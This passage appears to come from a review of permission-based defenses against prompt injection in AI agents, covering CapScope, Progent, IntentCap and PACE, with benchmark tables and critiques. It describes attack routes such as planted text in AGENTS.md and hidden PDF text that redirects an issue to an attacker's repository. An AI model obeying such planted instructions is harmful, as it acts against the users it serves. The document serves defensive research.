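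All three successful attacks began in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent gets wider permissions than it needs, or if planted text influences which permissions the main agent requests for it. In both cases the action must also be within the limit for the task. A patcher that reads a planted comment, for example, already has permission to edit source files.

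CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because the model often repeated a forbidden action after a refusal. It also failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the runner worked out the right change, but it never reached the patcher. The other three had working code but ran out of time.

CapScope's permissions are called capabilities, but Bouras and colleagues say CapScope is not a capability system in the strict sense. The model names a file or command as text, and CapScope looks up whether the agent may use it. This check covers only the call itself. For example, a permitted call to run the tests executes project code, which can do anything the surrounding sandbox allows.

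### What remains when a model writes the grant

In both Progent and CapScope, a language model infers the initial permissions before it reads any emails or project files. The model can still make mistakes, but an attacker has little chance to influence them. File names are a possible exception in CapScope, since anyone who contributes to a project can choose them. Bouras and colleagues didn't test attacks through file names.

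Once the grant is in place, ordinary code can guarantee that no call exceeds it, whatever the model reads later, but nothing guarantees that the grant is right. If the model mistakenly gives the runner permission to edit source files, the check will let the attack through every time.

Progent is also weak because it lets the model propose policy changes after reading outside text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an attack in a tool's result could loosen the policy this way. Automatically refusing every change that loosens the policy prevents this, but the agent in Progent's main example could then never finish the to-do list.

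### One source for each field

An argument in a tool call can satisfy a rule even if it comes from a source that should not have set it. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) describe a user who wants an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create an issue (a written report or request) in a particular GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. Both names are valid, and a list of banned websites would block neither.

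Their system, IntentCap, decides in advance which source may supply each field of a tool call:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions supply the procedure.
- Tool schemas supply the format of the call.
- Tool results and documents supply data, such as the contents of the tables.

A language model proposes a short-lived permission, called a lease, for each action, and ordinary code checks where every field came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to file an issue in a particular repository based on a PDF, and the PDF tells the agent to use an attacker's repository instead. The lease must point to the part of the user's request that names the repository. The PDF can influence the issue's text but not its destination, so the checker rejects the attacker's repository. The lease covers one issue and expires after use.

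A lease is an access rule for one action. It isn't strictly a capability, because the model still names the repository as text. But the initial grant is firmer than in CapScope, because it comes from the files the user selected, the destinations they named and the approvals they gave. The model can propose less than this but not more, so a mistake can stop legitimate work but can't add a destination. This protection depends on correct source labels. For example, if a user pastes in a document, the prototype doesn't let the document's text supply destinations or approvals.

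Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on recorded events from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. In the security test, it accepted none of the 3,746 events it should have rejected, and it passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on correct actions. When they treated all four sources as equally trusted, it accepted 94% of the events it should have rejected. This is unsurprising because the change removed the information the checker uses to make decisions.

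These tests did not require a live agent to complete a task, so they don't measure attack success rate or utility in the usual sense. Zheng and colleagues leave those measurements, and attacks designed to mislead the labeling, to future work.

The strict division of fields would also stop the agent from completing the request to send Bob a document when only the meeting notes contain his address, because a recipient is a destination and the notes may supply only data. The user would have to give the address or explicitly authorize the agent to take it from the notes.

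### PACE and its two checks

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines permissions with a record of where data came from. An ordinary program, not a language model, converts the user's request into permissions. Each one can limit the purpose, resource, arguments, number of uses and duration. Text that a model writes can't create or widen a permission. *PACE* calls the permissions "capabilities", but they are again access rules that a program compares with the call.

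PACE makes two checks just before a tool runs. The effect check works out what the call would do and compares that with the permissions. The path check uses a graph of earlier calls and results to determine whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced a dangerous call. This check detects values that the model copies exactly or encodes in certain common ways, but not values it has paraphrased or translated.

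Li and colleagues prove PACE's guarantees for its strict version, which blocks a call if either check fails. All their experiments use a more permissive version, in which the effect check can restore a call that the path check has blocked.

They tested it on eight benchmarks. The table shows results for AgentDojo and for AgentDyn's replanning tasks. In each cell, the first number is the attack success rate for the most successful type of attack, and the second is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed.

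| Benchmark | Model | No defense | Progent | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0 / 62.6 | 3.0 / 57.8 | 0.0 / 59.7 |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8 / 75.7 | 61.5 / 64.0 | 5.1 / 75.3 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0 / 73.8 | 69.0 / 62.9 | 8.1 / 72.1 |
| AgentDyn | Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.5 / 63.4 | 11.5 / 27.0 | 0.0 / 60.5 |
| AgentDyn | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19.5 / 65.0 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 0.1 / 63.6 |
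| AgentDyn | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5 / 74.8 | 5.5 / 11.3 | 0.0 / 73.6 |

PACE comes close to the undefended agents in utility and stops nearly all the attacks, including on tasks that CaMeL almost never completed. These results call for caution, partly because the researchers prepared policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark, although they fixed these before the final tests. They also adapted and ran the competing defenses themselves, and Progent did far worse here than in its own paper. In the detailed results, five consecutive figures for CaMeL on one benchmark are identical to those for an unrelated defense on another, which looks like a copying error.

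Without defenses, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, while one type of attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.6 Luna. The two groups used different setups, and Luna may be a weaker model despite its higher version number, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

A separate experiment turned parts of PACE on and off, using the Qwen model and a subset of the tasks. On AgentDojo, either check alone stopped every attack. The agent completed 76.8% of the tasks without any defense, 64.6% with only the effect check, and 13.6% with only the path check. On AgentDyn, it completed no tasks with only the path check.

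In the complete system's records on AgentDyn, the path check found a suspicious path in 5,842 of 6,647 calls. Outside text can influence nearly every call, so the path check alone blocks nearly everything. PACE stays useful because the effect check overrides the path check. Its good results therefore mostly support basing permissions on the request, and provide little evidence about provenance.

In this experiment, which used a subset of AgentDyn, even the full system completed only 33.3% of the tasks, half the undefended rate of 66.7%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the loss of at most three points on the full benchmark, and note that the subset has a different mix of tasks. Until someone repeats the tests, the small loss shown in the table for the full benchmark is less certain than it appears.

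### Attackers who know about the permissions

Narisetty and colleagues point out that most evidence for defenses outside the model comes from fixed sets of attacks, as did the evidence for the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defenses outside the model on paper, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, but attacked only Progent.

The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, which also wrote the policies. The experiment covered eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and was run three times. It tested two attacks, the benchmark's standard one and one that took account of how Progent works. The table gives average percentages.

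| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded in banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Attacks that succeeded in Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Attacks that succeeded in the office setting | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacks that succeeded, average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

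Progent withstood the adapted attack, but that attack may have been weak. It did worse than the standard attack in the Slack setting, perhaps because the changes aimed at Progent made it less persuasive to the agent. The office results don't show whether Progent works, because the model did not follow the planted instructions there even without a defense. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point and say that stronger attacks might succeed.

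Narisetty and colleagues also didn't test Progent's guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval, because they used the default settings, which let updates add permissions. Shi and colleagues had used the same settings to test three adapted attacks, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. In both studies, the low attack success rates depended partly on a language model not writing a bad policy.

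Li and colleagues used a program to search for attacks on PACE, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 targets. The program succeeded on 21 targets without a defense and on none with PACE. With only 30 targets, its true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%. All 30 targets were actions the user's request had not authorized, which should be the easiest for PACE to block.

Many attacks need only actions that the user's request already permits. Li and colleagues checked all 629 combinations of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo against the permissions that PACE derived from the requests. The attacker's goal required something outside those permissions in only 375 combinations (60%), including 60 of the 144 in banking. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and the account number is in a file, for example, the request has to permit a payment without specifying the account.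 A defense that relied on these permissions alone would have let the remaining attacks through. PACE's other checks must have stopped many of them, given its low attack success rates on the full benchmark.

### Writing rules and approving exceptions

Someone has to describe what each tool does before a program can limit its calls. PACE refuses any call if it lacks a description of the operation or any of its arguments, so developers must describe each tool they add. The typed approach in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* requires a specially built environment for each agent, but the type checker can find some mistakes before the agent runs.

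On Agent Security Bench, rules written by hand lowered the success rate of attacks against Progent from 3.9% to zero. Most of the attacks that had succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the people writing the rules knew which tools to trust. A company can also set fixed rules that no task policy can override, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes writing such policies by hand as error-prone, even with Progent's tools for finding contradictions.

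Language models can take over much of this work, but Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in Narisetty and colleagues' tests. Progent can be easy to install because it can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools. But the proxy can't check tools built into the agent, so a developer has to change the agent's code to cover those.

Users have to approve exceptions. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were requests for more permissions, which suggests that interruptions would be rare, but these are the hardest updates to judge. The user with the to-do list would have to approve access to email and Slack, and an attacker's request to send email could arrive in the same way. Rejecting anything unfamiliar would stop the task, but the guarantee no longer holds if the user accepts everything.

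None of these experiments measured how well people make such decisions. Shi and colleagues tested an approver who always said yes and a reviewer they assumed to be careful about security. Bouras and colleagues turned approval off, so the two repairs that lacked a necessary permission failed, though a developer might have granted it with one click.

An application can ask the user fewer questions by treating the user's choices as permissions, as a phone's file chooser does. If the user picks two PDFs and a repository from a menu, IntentCap already has the files and the destination in a form it can check. This works when users know at the start what the agent will need. A user who tells an agent to do whatever an email says lets the email's sender make those choices. Narisetty and colleagues know of no principled way to tell which tasks of this kind an agent can do safely.
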